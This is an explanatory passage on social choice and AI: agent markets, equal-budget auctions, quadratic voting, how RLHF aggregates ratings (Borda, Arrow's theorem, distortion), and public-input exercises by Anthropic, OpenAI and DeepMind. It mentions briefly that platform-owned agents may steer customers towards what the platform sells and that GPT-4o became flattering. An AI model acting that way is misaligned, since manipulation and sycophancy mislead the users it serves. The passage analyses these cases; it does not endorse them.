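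It also matters who owns the agent. Shahidi and colleagues distinguish agents that people bring with them from "bowling-shoe" agents, which a platform lends to its customers. A borrowed agent works smoothly on its own platform but may steer people towards whatever the platform wants to sell. In *Economists can help ensure the AI disruption brings society to the good*, a comment on their chapter, Rothschild predicts that consumers will end up with their own agents, which will deal directly with businesses' agents. Platforms could prevent this by blocking outside agents, which would make it harder for customers to leave and let the platforms keep most of the gains. Krier relies on users to abandon agents that serve someone else's interests. But the employees in Anthropic's Project Deal didn't notice when they had the weaker agent, and a biased agent may be just as hard to spot.

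Rothschild also supports Krier's case by pointing out that researchers often compare agents with an almost all-knowing ideal, when they should compare them with the people the agents would assist or replace. Few families have ever negotiated with a delivery company. The realistic alternatives to a rough bargain over fumes are a crude local rule and no protection, and the bargain may well be better than either.

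Trials so far are small. Project Deal involved household goods, not harms to outsiders. In the podcast, Krier says he thinks Edge Esmeralda, an experimental new town, is trying something out with agents. Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026) tested six language models on a board game in *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*. Two copies of the same model have to cross coloured squares and give up a matching chip for each one. One player starts with red chips and the other with blue, so on many boards they have to trade. In one version, a player can promise to use its own chips for the other's later moves and then break the promise.

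The models did poorly on boards where one player could finish alone and the other needed help. A poor family is in a similar position to the player who needs help if a delivery company already has the right to use the family's street. The players cooperated better than they did with ordinary trading when they could first negotiate a contract that the game would enforce. This supports Krier's view that agents need something like a court to enforce their agreements.

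### Equal budgets and the envy test

Tomašev and colleagues address wealth more directly. They suggest that what they call a "sandbox economy", a set of digital markets in which AI agents trade with one another, could have its own currency. Every user would start with the same amount of it, however much money they have elsewhere. Their agents would bid for shared resources, such as computing power, private datasets, specialised tools and places at the front of the queue.

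The idea comes from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who imagined castaways dividing an island's resources by auction, each with the same number of clamshells to spend. The division passes his *envy test* if nobody prefers another person's bundle, including any unspent clamshells, to their own.

Suppose Maya and Tom use credits to bid for 100 hours of computing and 100 searches of a private archive. Maya makes animations, so an hour is worth 2 units to her and a search is worth 1. Tom writes history, so an hour is worth 1 unit to him and a search is worth 2. Credits are worthless after the auction, and prices adjust until everything sells.

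| | Equal budgets (300 credits each) | Unequal budgets (Maya 500, Tom 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Price of an hour | 3 credits | 4 credits |
| Price of a search | 3 credits | 2 credits |
| Maya gets | 100 hours | 100 hours and 50 searches |
| Tom gets | 100 searches | 50 searches |
| Tom's value for his own bundle | 200 units | 100 units |
| Tom's value for Maya's bundle | 100 units | 200 units |
| Envy test | Passes | Fails |

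With equal budgets, the outcome always passes the envy test. Both people face the same prices and have the same amount to spend, so Tom could have bought Maya's bundle and chose not to. With unequal budgets, her bundle costs 500 credits and he has 100, so he could not have bought it. The unequal outcome is still Pareto efficient, so the envy test rules out some outcomes that Pareto efficiency allows.

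Budgets can be somewhat unequal without producing envy when people have different tastes, because they compete for different things. If Maya had 400 credits and Tom 200, an hour would cost 4 credits and a search 2, and each would get the same bundle as under equal budgets.

The example also depends on goods that people can divide. If two people want one indivisible thing, no allocation of it passes the test unless the winner compensates the loser, as *Asymptotic Subsidies for Envy-Free Allocation* (2026) explains. A Delaware judge used this solution in November 2025 for a couple who couldn't agree on who should keep their dog, ordering an auction in which one of them would get the dog and the other the money (Dale, Ellermeyer and Schwartz, *Two Questions When Solving Coasean Disputes Between Parties with Private Information*, 2026).

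Say Tucker is worth $3,000 to one partner and $1,000 to the other. If the first keeps the dog and pays the second $1,000, neither would want to swap places. But the first may have offered more only because they were richer, so a lack of envy in a single deal is weak evidence of fairness unless both started with equal budgets. The person who owes compensation must also be able to afford it. *Envy-free Allocations with Individual Payments* (2026) shows that when budgets are limited, even determining whether suitable payments exist can be as hard as a packing problem known to be very difficult.

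### Selling credits, bidding badly and filling the pool

Equal budgets last only as long as people can't trade them away. Suppose Tom is behind on his rent and sells Maya 200 of his 300 credits for cash. She now has 500 and he has 100, the same unequal budgets as in the table. He may be glad he sold, because he needs the cash, but money has determined the result of the auction. If the rules forbid the sale, Maya can pay Tom to bid for computing hours and pass them on to her. A ban would therefore have to cover trading the resources as well as the credits, and Tom would still be behind on his rent.

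Tomašev and colleagues accept that a completely sealed economy would be useless, since agents also have to deal with ordinary businesses. They would consider letting people exchange the special currency for ordinary money, with regulation and perhaps human oversight to keep the exchange from defeating the currency's purpose. They don't think any single organisation can control how much ordinary money enters the economy, because that depends on what everyone does.

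People can also get around equal budgets by creating fake users, since someone with ten accounts gets 3,000 credits instead of 300. Shahidi and colleagues expect fake users to become harder to detect as agents spread. They discuss government digital identities. They also discuss iris scans that show an account belongs to a unique human, but these would help only if very many people signed up.

Tomašev and colleagues also concede that giving agents equal credits doesn't make them equally good at bidding. An agent that negotiates better may also plan its bids better or get more out of each computing hour. Publicly funded agents of the kind Krier suggests would reduce this advantage. People who have no agent, or don't want one to bid for them, would need some other way to take part.

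Somebody also has to decide what goes into the pool. Companies own much of the computing power and data and sell it for dollars, so they would have to donate some of it, or a government would have to buy it or require them to hand it over. Whoever fills the pool can keep the most valuable resources out of it. For example, an auction of spare computing time at night could pass the envy test while companies sold the daytime hours to the highest bidder.

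Credits have worked on a small scale inside computing systems. In one called Karma, users earn credits when others borrow their unused share of a resource, and their balances later determine who gets priority. Such a system is easier to run than a public economy because its users already share it and know what there is to divide.

### Quadratic voting

Auctions suit things that people can use separately, but all users of a shared model get the same default behaviour. Although equal budgets reversed the choice in the earlier example of a hundred users, the envy test is no use there because no user has a different default to envy.

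*Quadratic voting* is a design for such collective choices. Each person gets an equal number of credits to spread over many questions, and votes on any one question get steadily more expensive:

cost in credits = (number of votes)²

One vote costs 1 credit, two cost 4 and ten cost 100. The second vote alone costs 3 credits and the third costs 5, so people keep buying votes on a question only while they care enough to pay for the next one. Someone who cares three times as much will buy roughly three times as many.

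In another earlier example, ninety users with little at stake outvoted ten who had much more to gain. If everyone has 100 credits, the ten can spend them all on this question and cast 100 votes between them. The ninety will lose if they cast one vote each and save their other credits for things they care about more. If they each use just 4 credits to cast two votes, they will win by 180 to 100. The method therefore protects a minority only if the majority has better uses for its credits.

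If people bought votes with dollars, someone who spent 100 times as much as another person would get ten times as many votes, so wealth would still matter, but less than in a market. Fake accounts would be a worse problem than in an auction, because ten accounts can cast one vote each for a total of 10 credits, while one account needs 100 credits to cast ten votes.

In 2019, Democrats in the Colorado House of Representatives used quadratic voting, with 100 tokens each, to rank bills that needed funding. They knew exactly who was entitled to vote, but a company with a billion accounts would have to find out how many people were behind them before it could give each person an equal budget.

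## Treating ratings as votes: how human feedback is aggregated

Most AI companies shape their chatbots through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare answers and the model learns to give the kind they prefer. This is close to an election. An and Du (2026), in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, point out that when people disagree, the training settles the disagreement by a particular voting rule, even if its designers mean to stay neutral. Raters don't bid for answers, so a rich rater's choice counts for no more than a poor rater's. That makes ratings look like a cure for wealth-weighted preferences, but they lose information that prices carry, and money can still affect who gets to rate.

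### From comparisons to scores

Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, describe the standard procedure:

1. A rater sees a prompt with two answers and picks the better one.
2. The company fits a *reward model*, which gives every answer a score. If two answers score r₁ and r₂, the model predicts that a rater will pick the first with probability 1/(1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂)). Equal scores mean 50 percent, and a lead of one point means 73 percent. The fit chooses the scores that make the raters' actual choices most likely.
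3. The company trains the AI to give high-scoring answers, with a penalty for straying far from its earlier behaviour.

The second step assumes that all raters share one scale and differ only by random error. Real raters also differ in income, religion and taste, but the reward model has no information about these differences. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) shows that the fitted model then ranks answers by *Borda count*, an 18th-century voting rule, if raters compare all pairs equally often and each answer can have any score. With three candidates, a voter's first choice gets two points, the second one point and the last none.

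Suppose 55 raters rank three answers A, B, C and 45 rank them B, C, A. A gets 110 points (55 × 2), B gets 145 (55 + 45 × 2) and C gets 45. B wins, although a majority prefers A to both of the others. The fitted scores are about 0.53 for B, 0 for A and −0.99 for C, and they misstate every comparison:

| Comparison | Raters who prefer the first | Reward model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| A or B | 55% | 37% |
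| A or C | 55% | 73% |
| B or C | 100% | 82% |

No single scale can reproduce the middle column. B's unanimous win over C raises B's score so much that the model also predicts a comfortable win over A.

The third step can turn a modest lead into one where the AI gives the leading answer almost every time. In theory, training multiplies the starting probability of each answer by e^(strength × score). If the AI at first gave each answer a third of the time, training at a strength of 1 would make it give B 55 percent of the time and A 33 percent, while a strength of 5 would raise B to 93 percent.

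B may still be the right winner, since nobody ranks it last, whereas 45 raters rank A last. Halpern and colleagues note that Borda favours widely acceptable answers over divisive ones, and that critics think this rewards blandness. If the 55 barely prefer A and the 45 detest it, B is the better choice, but rankings don't record how strongly raters feel.

The rule also gives raters a reason to lie. If 36 of A's 55 supporters claim to rank B last, B's total falls to 109 and A wins by a point.

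### What Arrow's theorem rules out

Take C off the list and A beats B by 55 to 45. The presence of C, which nobody ranks first, decides which of the other two wins. Arrow's theorem concerns this kind of dependence. With three or more options, no method that always gives a complete and consistent group ranking can meet all the modest conditions mentioned earlier:

- **Unanimity.** If everyone prefers X to Y, the group ranks X above Y.
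- **Independence.** The group's ranking of X and Y depends only on how individuals rank those two.
- **No dictator.** No one person's ranking always prevails.

A reward model produces a complete and consistent ranking because its scores are numbers. The method used to fit it must therefore violate one of the other conditions. The standard fit violates independence, as do all the alternatives that *Differential Voting* (An, Nakshbandi and Du, 2026) compares with it.

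The theorem is narrower than people often assume. It doesn't show that all voting rules are equally bad, or that conflicts arise often. If opinions line up on a single scale from cautious to permissive, for example, majority voting among an odd number of people gives a consistent ranking. The theorem also doesn't cover methods that use measures of how much each person cares, if those measures can be compared between people. It doesn't cover methods that choose an answer by lottery either, though related theorems limit those.

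Real training can fail even the unanimity condition, which the Borda count meets. A reward model has to score answers it has never seen, so it applies one set of learned weights to features that all answers share. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) explains the problem with a small geometric example, to which the labels "accuracy" and "clarity" are added here. Suppose raters care mostly about accuracy and a little about clarity, but the answers they compare differ mostly in clarity. If the model's total weight is limited, training will put that weight on clarity. The model may then score a slightly clearer answer above a slightly more accurate one, although every rater would choose the more accurate one.

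Hollender and Kraiczy prove that more flexible formulas, including some simple neural networks, can fail in the same way. Their proofs rely on specially built cases, so they don't show how often the large reward models that companies use make this mistake.

### What is lost when people only rank

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) measures how much harm the missing information can do. It defines a method's *distortion* as the worst-case ratio between the best average utility users could have had and the average utility the method gives them. A distortion of 2 means that users may get, on average, only half the utility that was possible.

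They assume that each user's utility for an answer lies between 0 and 1, and that people choose the better of two answers more reliably when the difference in utility is larger. As in the model of choice discussed earlier, β measures this reliability. If people pick the worst possible answer over the best one 1 percent of the time, β is about 4.6.

Suppose that ten users in a hundred gain 1 unit from an answer X and nothing from any other, while the other ninety gain nothing from X and 0.048 units from every other answer. When X is compared with another answer, the ten choose X 99 percent of the time. The ninety hardly care, so they choose against X only about 55 percent of the time. Out of a hundred votes, X gets 9.9 from the ten and 40.1 from the ninety, for a total of 50. Every comparison between answers is a tie, so the vote totals can't be used to find out that X is worth 10 units to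 the group and any other answer only 4.3. A method that relies on these totals has to guess, and if there are many possible answers, it will almost certainly miss X.

When each rater makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β)

which is about 2.34 for a β of 4.6. One method achieves this figure. In *Nash learning*, the AI trains to give answers that raters would prefer, at least half the time, to those of any rival version of itself. Standard human feedback training has a worse guarantee, somewhere above 2.34 and at most the square of that number, about 5.5.

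Those figures apply if training can change the AI's behaviour without limit. If the AI has to stay near its starting point, the distortion of standard training can grow exponentially with β. This can happen when raters mostly compare answers with one that the AI will hardly ever give. Training then fits those comparisons closely and fits the choice between the AI's likely answers less accurately. If the company pairs answers in certain lopsided ways, the distortion has no upper limit.

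Gölz and colleagues prove what can happen in the worst case, but they don't estimate how close real training comes to it. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the standard fit does rank answers by average utility if raters disagree to the same extent and in the same pattern about every answer.

If everyone were equally rich, X would win in a market because the ten would outbid the ninety. But as in the earlier examples, prices reflect both how strongly people care and how much they can afford. Giving everyone an equal budget of credits could separate the two, but ordinary raters have no credits to save or spend.

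### Who gets to rate

The raters are often a small and unusual group. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026) write that companies have often relied on crowdworkers, technology workers and university students, mostly from rich Western countries, and that providers disclose little about the process. No public register lists who rated the answers used to train the leading chatbots.

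Paid raters also follow instructions. For InstructGPT, an early model trained this way, OpenAI asked them to consider whether answers were helpful, honest and harmless, and then merged their judgements into a single score. A rater who follows such instructions is more like a juror than a voter, because the company has already chosen the question.

Users can rate answers too, as they did before the update that made GPT-4o so flattering. If a company weights every rating equally, someone who rates twenty answers a day has twenty times the influence of someone who rates one. Given the gap in Claude use described earlier, the average working-age Singaporean would have about 23 times as many votes as the average Nigerian if people in both countries rated the same share of answers. A company could cap or reweight the ratings, but outsiders can't see whether it does.

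Siththaranjan and colleagues offer a hypothetical case in which wealth decides the result without anybody paying for a vote. A company sells an AI adviser to college applicants, and perhaps 80 percent of its customers come from high-income families. These customers prefer not to read about Pell Grants, an American aid programme for low-income students, so their ratings teach the adviser to mention the grants less. Every rating counts equally, but most of the people who would have voted the other way aren't customers. The change is slightly more convenient for the majority, but poorer students may not learn how they could afford college.

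### What 1,500 people asked for

A more representative group of raters would still disagree. PRISM, an existing survey that covered 75 countries, asked people to describe in their own words how an AI should behave. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale analysed 1,500 people's answers. Truthfulness was the only widely shared demand, at 49 percent. Friendliness and care followed at 23 percent, usefulness and politeness at 22 percent each, and safety at 21 percent.

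People also meant different things by truth. Some wanted reliable sources or expert consensus, some wanted to hear all sides and decide for themselves, and some wanted facts, even unpopular ones. Other wishes conflicted openly. Of the people who mentioned whether an AI should seem human, 57 percent wanted it to and 33 percent didn't. Of those who mentioned guardrails, 65 percent wanted them and 23 percent objected, some of them calling the rules censorship. Many people attached conditions to their wishes, such as that an AI should never sound human unless the user asks, and they can't express such conditions by choosing between two answers.

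The 49 percent figure probably understates agreement about truth. The replies averaged 40 words, people may not mention what they take for granted, and nobody asked for less truthfulness. Sorting the replies into categories also required judgement, and two human coders agreed only moderately. The respondents were English-speaking crowdworkers, few of them from Africa, South America or Asia, so the sample can't show what people worldwide want.

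A rater who wants the truth won't necessarily vote for it. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale checked 50 of the survey participants' conversations with chatbots. Twelve contained factual claims, and nine of those had at least one error. In two cases the user picked the answer with the most mistakes. The sample is tiny, but the result fits the earlier experiments in which audiences rewarded claims they couldn't check.

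### Changing the rule

Several proposals change how training counts the votes. An and colleagues replace the standard fit's *loss function*, the formula it minimises, with smooth versions of two older voting rules. *Copeland* counts how many head-to-head contests an answer wins. *Kemeny* picks the ranking that contradicts the fewest individual comparisons. Both would choose A in the example of 55 and 45 raters, as would Nash learning. In tests on synthetic data, the formulas reproduced the intended voting rules. This lets a company choose its rule deliberately, but synthetic data can't show whether real users would be happier with the result. Copeland also discards even more information than Borda, because it treats a win by 51 to 49 the same as a win by 99 to 1.

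Companies may already be using the Copeland voting rule by accident. Halpern and colleagues note that many prominent systems reduce each set of ratings to a majority verdict before fitting the scores, which turns the standard method into Copeland.

All these rules can still give a bare majority everything. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, instead want each answer to appear roughly in proportion to the number of people who like it best. Comparisons don't always reveal those numbers, but they set upper limits on them. In the example, only 55 raters prefer A to B, so at most 55 can have A as their favourite. At most 45 can favour B, and none can favour C, because everyone prefers B to C. The limits add up to 100, so those must be the actual numbers, and a fully proportional AI would give A 55 percent of the time and B 45 percent. Kim and colleagues report that their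 method worked in recommendation tasks and in training a language model. It also limits how much a group can gain by lying about its preferences.

Proportionality makes sense for matters of taste, and it might improve an AI that suggests stories or recipes, but it is a poor rule for facts. If a tenth of raters believe that a vaccine is dangerous, having the AI agree with them in a tenth of conversations doesn't make anyone better informed.

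Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a method that keeps track of disagreement. Their reward model learns a range of possible scores for each answer, so the AI can avoid answers whose range includes very low scores. They tested it on ratings in which some people had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. An ordinary reward model trained on these mixed ratings preferred the harmful answer to the safe one for 25 percent of *jailbreaks*, prompts written to trick an AI into breaking its rules. The most cautious version of the new method reduced that to 13 percent, while accuracy at predicting which answer raters found more helpful fell only from 68 to 66 percent. In effect, the method gives extra weight to whoever objects most, which is more appropriate when the AI is asked for instructions for making weapons than when it is asked for jokes.

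If each rater makes only one comparison, a population that doesn't care looks the same as one split between two passionate camps. The easiest fix may be to ask each rater for a second comparison. Halpern and colleagues describe results showing that two comparisons per rater can reveal the mix of opinions in a population under fairly mild conditions. The time a rater takes to decide also gives some indication of how much they care.

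Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale write that developers have not yet applied such methods to widely available models.

### Candidates that nobody nominated

Voting theory usually starts from a fixed list of candidates, but an AI can write an endless number of answers to a question. Raters see only a few of them, and the reward model estimates scores for the rest. The result about Borda counts therefore describes an ideal case with unlimited ratings and a separate score for every answer.

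Whoever produces the list of answers can also change the winner. Adding C to the comparisons turned B's defeat into a victory, yet C might just be B with a typing error, which would explain why everyone ranks it lower. This could happen without anyone intending it, because AI systems produce many near-copies of the answers they are most likely to give. Halpern and colleagues describe a repair that gives less weight to answers that closely resemble many others. But it assumes that preferences change gradually as the wording changes, so it wouldn't cover a small error that every rater notices.

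Hollender and Kraiczy suggest designing the list of comparisons deliberately. They prove that, under some further assumptions, a simple reward model respects unanimous preferences if the comparisons evenly cover every kind of difference between answers. The model can still contradict consistent majorities. A company would also have to decide which differences count, for example whether a change in tone matters as much as a change in the facts.

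An open list also has an advantage. Suppose A answers a medical question in full and B adds warnings that A's supporters find patronising. An AI could write a fourth answer that gives all the information first and explains one real danger at the end, and perhaps all 100 raters would prefer it. Nobody could have found that answer by counting votes for A, B and C, whatever the method, without also asking the raters what they disliked about those three.

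## Public input and deliberation in writing rules for AI

Asking raters what they disliked about an answer is a small step towards *deliberation*, in which people give reasons, hear other people's and may change their minds before they decide. Since 2023, AI companies and researchers have asked samples of the public how AI systems should behave, more often without deliberation than with it. These exercises give every participant the same say, including people who would never pay for a chatbot, but the company still decides what to do with the results.

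### A constitution from a thousand Americans

In 2023 Anthropic trained Claude partly through Constitutional AI, a method in which a model compares answers against a written list of principles, its "constitution", and learns to give the answers that fit better. Anthropic chose the principles itself. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, asked the public to propose the principles instead.

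The organisers recruited 1,002 American adults who matched the population by age, gender, income and region. They left out people who had never come across generative AI, because a pilot without this filter had produced poor data. Participants used Polis, an online platform, to vote on short statements about how a chatbot should behave and to add their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The organisers then removed duplicates, nonsense and anything that training couldn't achieve, which left 275 statements.

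To choose among these statements, software grouped participants who voted alike. It found two groups, one nearly twice the size of the other. Each statement's score was the share of one group that agreed with it multiplied by the share of the other group that agreed.

Suppose the larger group has two-thirds of the participants. Rule X has the support of 95 percent of the larger group and 60 percent of the smaller one, or 83 percent of all participants. Rule Y has the support of 80 percent of each group. An ordinary vote would favour X, but multiplying the two groups' support rates gives Y the higher score (0.64 against 0.57) because Y has strong support in both groups.

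*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the process is still "a kind of rule by the majority". The scoring partly addresses this objection. The lowest-scoring statement included scored about 0.72, which requires roughly 85 percent support in each of the two groups, or 72 percent in one if the other is unanimous. But the method protects only the groups the software finds. Forty people who share a minority religion would have little influence if they voted like everyone else on most statements and objected strongly to one.

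The organisers added the top statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's constitution. About half the ideas appeared in both lists. The public's list put more emphasis on objectivity, hearing all sides and being accessible to people with disabilities. Its rules also more often described what the model should do instead of what it should avoid.

Huang and colleagues then trained two models that differed only in their constitutions, one using the public's and the other Anthropic's. The model with the public's constitution showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test and did about as well as the other in language and mathematics. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained at length why scientists think it was real, while the other model refused to answer. Paid raters found the two about equally helpful. They judged the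 model with Anthropic's constitution slightly more harmless, and the margin implies they would prefer it in about 53 of 100 comparisons.

Huang and colleagues had no direct measure of how closely either model followed its constitution, so they don't know how many of the public's rules the model trained on them learned to follow. They also didn't ask participants what the model should do when two rules conflict. Anthropic later added one principle from the exercise, on disability, to the constitution for Claude 3, a family of models it released in March 2024 and has since replaced.

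### What OpenAI adopted and declined

OpenAI's Model Spec is a public document that describes how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports how the company compared this existing document with the views of about 1,000 people in 19 countries. All of them could read English, and about a third lived in the United States. Each person reviewed between 5 and 20 prompts on contested subjects, ranked four possible answers to each prompt and explained the ranking.

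OpenAI then had its model GPT-5 Thinking rank the same answers according to the Spec. On average, participants agreed with the model about 80 percent of the time. This figure may overstate support for the Spec, since the model had also trained on data about human preferences and could have agreed with participants for reasons that aren't in the document. Disagreements were most common over political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

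Researchers, and separately a reasoning model, turned the disagreements into proposed changes, and OpenAI's internal reviewers decided which to accept. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025) and LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) summarise three of the decisions:

- OpenAI adopted clearer wording on political content. The Spec would allow persuasive material for a broad audience whatever the topic, including material about a particular politician or party, as long as it didn't manipulate people by exploiting their characteristics.
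- It declined to allow more political content tailored to particular people or groups, which many participants wanted. It cited the risk of targeting individuals on a large scale.
- It put off allowing erotica for consenting adults, which a large share of participants supported. It said it agreed in principle but needed better safeguards first.

OpenAI had good reason not to treat participants' rankings as binding. Participants had judged each answer separately, so they could approve of erotica without considering children's safety, or of tailored persuasion without imagining a million such messages before an election. This was an equally good reason to give them the missing information and ask again, but OpenAI didn't check its final proposals with them.

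### Discussion before the vote

Deliberation can change the preferences that a vote would count. In the earlier example, Ann, Ben and Carl's rankings of three ways to answer questions about drug doses went in a circle. Carl liked warnings least, perhaps because he thought nobody read them. If Ben showed him that a short warning about mixing a painkiller with alcohol prevents poisonings, Carl might come to prefer an answer with warnings to a full answer without them. Warnings would then beat each of the other options by two votes to one. Discussion could also turn a consistent ranking into a circular one, but at least people would be voting with better information.

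Public input can also raise considerations that the people in charge had missed. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation* gives the example of American kidney transplants. In the early 2000s, the rules for allocating kidneys took account of how long patients had waited and how many years of life they stood to gain. People objected that this might discriminate against the elderly and ignored how urgent a case was. The process took 20 years and included public consultation. The resulting formula weighed ten variables, and doctors and patient groups praised it.

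Researchers at Google DeepMind built the Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, to make deliberation much faster. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested it on 5,734 people in the United Kingdom. It works as follows:

1. The members of a small group, usually five people, each write a short opinion in private on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
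2. A language model drafts many statements that the group might endorse, and another model predicts how each member would rank them.
3. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings, with equal weight for each member, and selects which drafts to show.
4. The members rank these drafts and write criticisms of the winner.
5. The system uses the criticisms to draft new statements. The members rank those too, then choose between the original winner and the revised one.

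The voting rule prevents near-identical drafts from splitting the vote, whereas under a Borda count a near-copy can change the winner.

To compare the system with human mediators, Tessler and colleagues formed 75 groups of six, made one member of each group the mediator, and offered that person a generous bonus for writing the statement the group liked best. The groups preferred the system's statement to the human's 56 percent of the time. The system's statements were longer, but people still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers adjusted for length. The human mediators had some training but weren't professionals, so the result doesn't show that the system would beat an experienced mediator.

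Deliberation also left groups less divided. The gap between the majority's share and the minority's share on a proposal grew by about 8 percentage points on average. The gap didn't grow in groups whose members only read one another's opinions, so the search for a common statement seems to have mattered.

Minorities gained influence over the group statements, but opinion within the groups tended to move towards the majority. Tessler and colleagues used software to place each opinion and statement on a scale from disagreement to agreement, then estimated how much weight each side had in the text. Minorities made up 29 percent of the divided groups on average. Their weight was 0.29 in the first statements and 0.36 in the revised ones, so their criticisms gave them more than a proportional share. The majority grew in 29 to 32 percent of discussions, while the minority grew in 20 to 26 percent.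 Members wrote in private, which should have limited social pressure, and groups that saw more majority-leaning statements didn't shift more.

Tessler and colleagues repeated the exercise with 200 people chosen to represent the British population, who met online for three one-hour sessions. Support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39 to 51 percent, but views on Brexit didn't change. The sessions had no expert testimony and the system can't check facts, so although people reconsidered their views, they may not have become better informed.

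Those discussions weren't about AI, and nobody trained a chatbot on the results. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, in *Utility Engineering* (2025), did train a model to match a citizens' assembly, but they simulated the citizens. They built profiles from American census data on characteristics such as age, job and income, and had a language model choose between pairs of outcomes as each person might. They then trained the small Llama-3.1-8B model to reproduce the assembly's spread of answers. Training raised the model's agreement with the assembly's majority on test questions from 73.2 to 90.6 percent.

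Mazeika and colleagues' experiment with simulated citizens is good evidence that developers can give a small model a chosen group's preferences, but poor evidence of what Americans want, since a model simulating a retired farmer may get the farmer's preferences wrong. The paper describes no discussion among the simulated citizens, so the experiment leaves out the part of an assembly in which people change their minds.

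### Small samples, chosen questions and cheap ratings

The political scientist James Fishkin argues that equality, mass participation and deliberation are hard to combine. An election can include everyone equally but doesn't make them think the issues through. An online forum is open to all, though organised groups may dominate it. A citizens' assembly gives its members equal voices and time to think, but only a few people can attend. Systems like the Habermas Machine might make the three easier to combine because a modern language model can read a thousand opinions at once. So far, Tessler and colleagues have tested the Habermas Machine only with groups of about five people.

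A random sample of 1,000 people is large enough to estimate majority opinion to within about 3 percentage points, but it would include only about ten members of a group that makes up 1% of the population, far too few for a company to learn what that group wants. The exclusion of people who can't take part is a bigger problem. OpenAI required participants to read English, which excluded most of the people whose languages its models serve worst.

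Organisers also influence the result through the questions they ask. Huang and colleagues wrote 21 statements to start the voting, seven of them based on Anthropic's constitution. They removed a proposal that the AI should report illegal activity, because a constitution alone can't make a model do that. OpenAI chose the prompts and supplied the answers for people to rank. These choices were mostly sensible, but participants had no way to ask whether a company should build a product at all.

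Like an ordinary ballot, most of these methods don't record how strongly people care. The Habermas Machine uses rankings partly because people could exaggerate if asked how much they liked each statement. OpenAI's researchers did ask for ratings in *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), which published criteria from the same 1,000 people, who had rated what an answer should do or avoid from −10 to 10.

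The ratings also reveal conflicts. When the model discussed the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, participants wanted it both to avoid religious commentary and to explain the Islamic context. The researchers then asked 982 people, most of them from the original group, to rank new answers. Participants preferred the answer that scored higher on the criteria a little over 60 percent of the time. When the researchers combined everyone's rankings, the scores correctly predicted about three-quarters of the comparisons.

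Participants can give a 10 as freely as a 1, so someone who wants more influence can rate everything at the extremes. Quadratic voting would discourage this by giving each participant a limited number of credits. Hitzig and colleagues also produced a shorter list of up to four compatible criteria for each prompt, but they warn that this list often reflects the dominant views in the sample.

### Who has the final say

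OpenAI released CoVal as a research dataset in January 2026 and stresses that the criteria represent the participants' views, not its own. Two months later, OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explained who decides what the Spec says. Any employee can propose a change, and senior staff from across the company approve the final version. Public feedback is one input, alongside internal problems, safety policy and new products.

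Of the changes these exercises produced, the new wording on political content comes closest to governing a current product. OpenAI said in 2025 that it would include the wording in the next version of the Spec, and it trains its models to follow the Spec, though it says they don't yet do so fully. OpenAI could also reverse the change in a later internal review without consulting the participants. These panels can only give advice, unlike an elected legislature, which can pass a law that a company dislikes.

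### Rules that customers dislike

A company that bound itself to a public panel's decisions could still lose customers to a rival that didn't. The size of that risk depends on how much the panel and the customers disagree. In Huang and colleagues' experiment, raters barely distinguished the model trained on the public's constitution from the one trained on Anthropic's, which suggests that adopting a public constitution needn't drive many customers away. However, the raters were paid to compare answers and weren't deciding whether to renew a subscription.

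Much of OpenAI's Model Spec consists of defaults, such as a balanced tone, that users can override. OpenAI could let a panel choose these and lose little business, because dissatisfied customers could change them. Hard rules, which no user can override, are more likely to drive customers away. They are also the rules that protect outsiders, and OpenAI says it is less likely to adopt public suggestions about rules with higher authority.

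OpenAI's handling of the erotica proposal shows how a company weighs its customers' wishes. In October 2025, seven weeks after OpenAI reported putting the idea off, Sam Altman announced that ChatGPT would allow erotica for adults. He said that earlier restrictions had made the product "less useful/enjoyable to many users" and that the company now had better tools for dealing with mental health risks (AllSides, *OpenAI to ‘Relax’ Restrictions for Adults, Will Allow ‘Erotica’*, 2025). When critics objected, he replied that OpenAI was not the "moral police of the world" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn’t the ‘moral police of the world’*, 2025).

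That explanation fits OpenAI's earlier statement that it needed safeguards first. But Altman justified the change by saying users wanted it, and the public sample had wanted it too, so we can't tell from this episode whose wishes counted for more. The return of GPT-4o is better evidence, because paying customers got the model back within days of protesting, without a survey or a long review. However, restoring an old model is also much easier than building a new safeguard.

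Flattery would be a harder test, because the public and the customers may want different things. The Americans who wrote a constitution for an AI model asked for objectivity, yet people in experiments prefer chatbots that agree with them. Under OpenAI's Spec, models should avoid sycophancy, and the company commits to optimising answers for users' benefit, not for revenue or unhelpful time spent in the product. A provider could measure how many subscribers such a rule drives away by applying it to a random half of them and comparing cancellations between the two halves over the following year. Neither Huang and colleagues nor OpenAI, in its accounts of its public consultations, reports a test of this kind.

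Companies can maintain some unpopular rules. OpenAI kept its limit on tailored political content even though many participants wanted it relaxed and campaigns would presumably pay for such content. The limit protects voters, most of whom have no part in the sale. But it doesn't stop a campaign from buying the same service from a less scrupulous provider, and OpenAI's panels can't bind its competitors.
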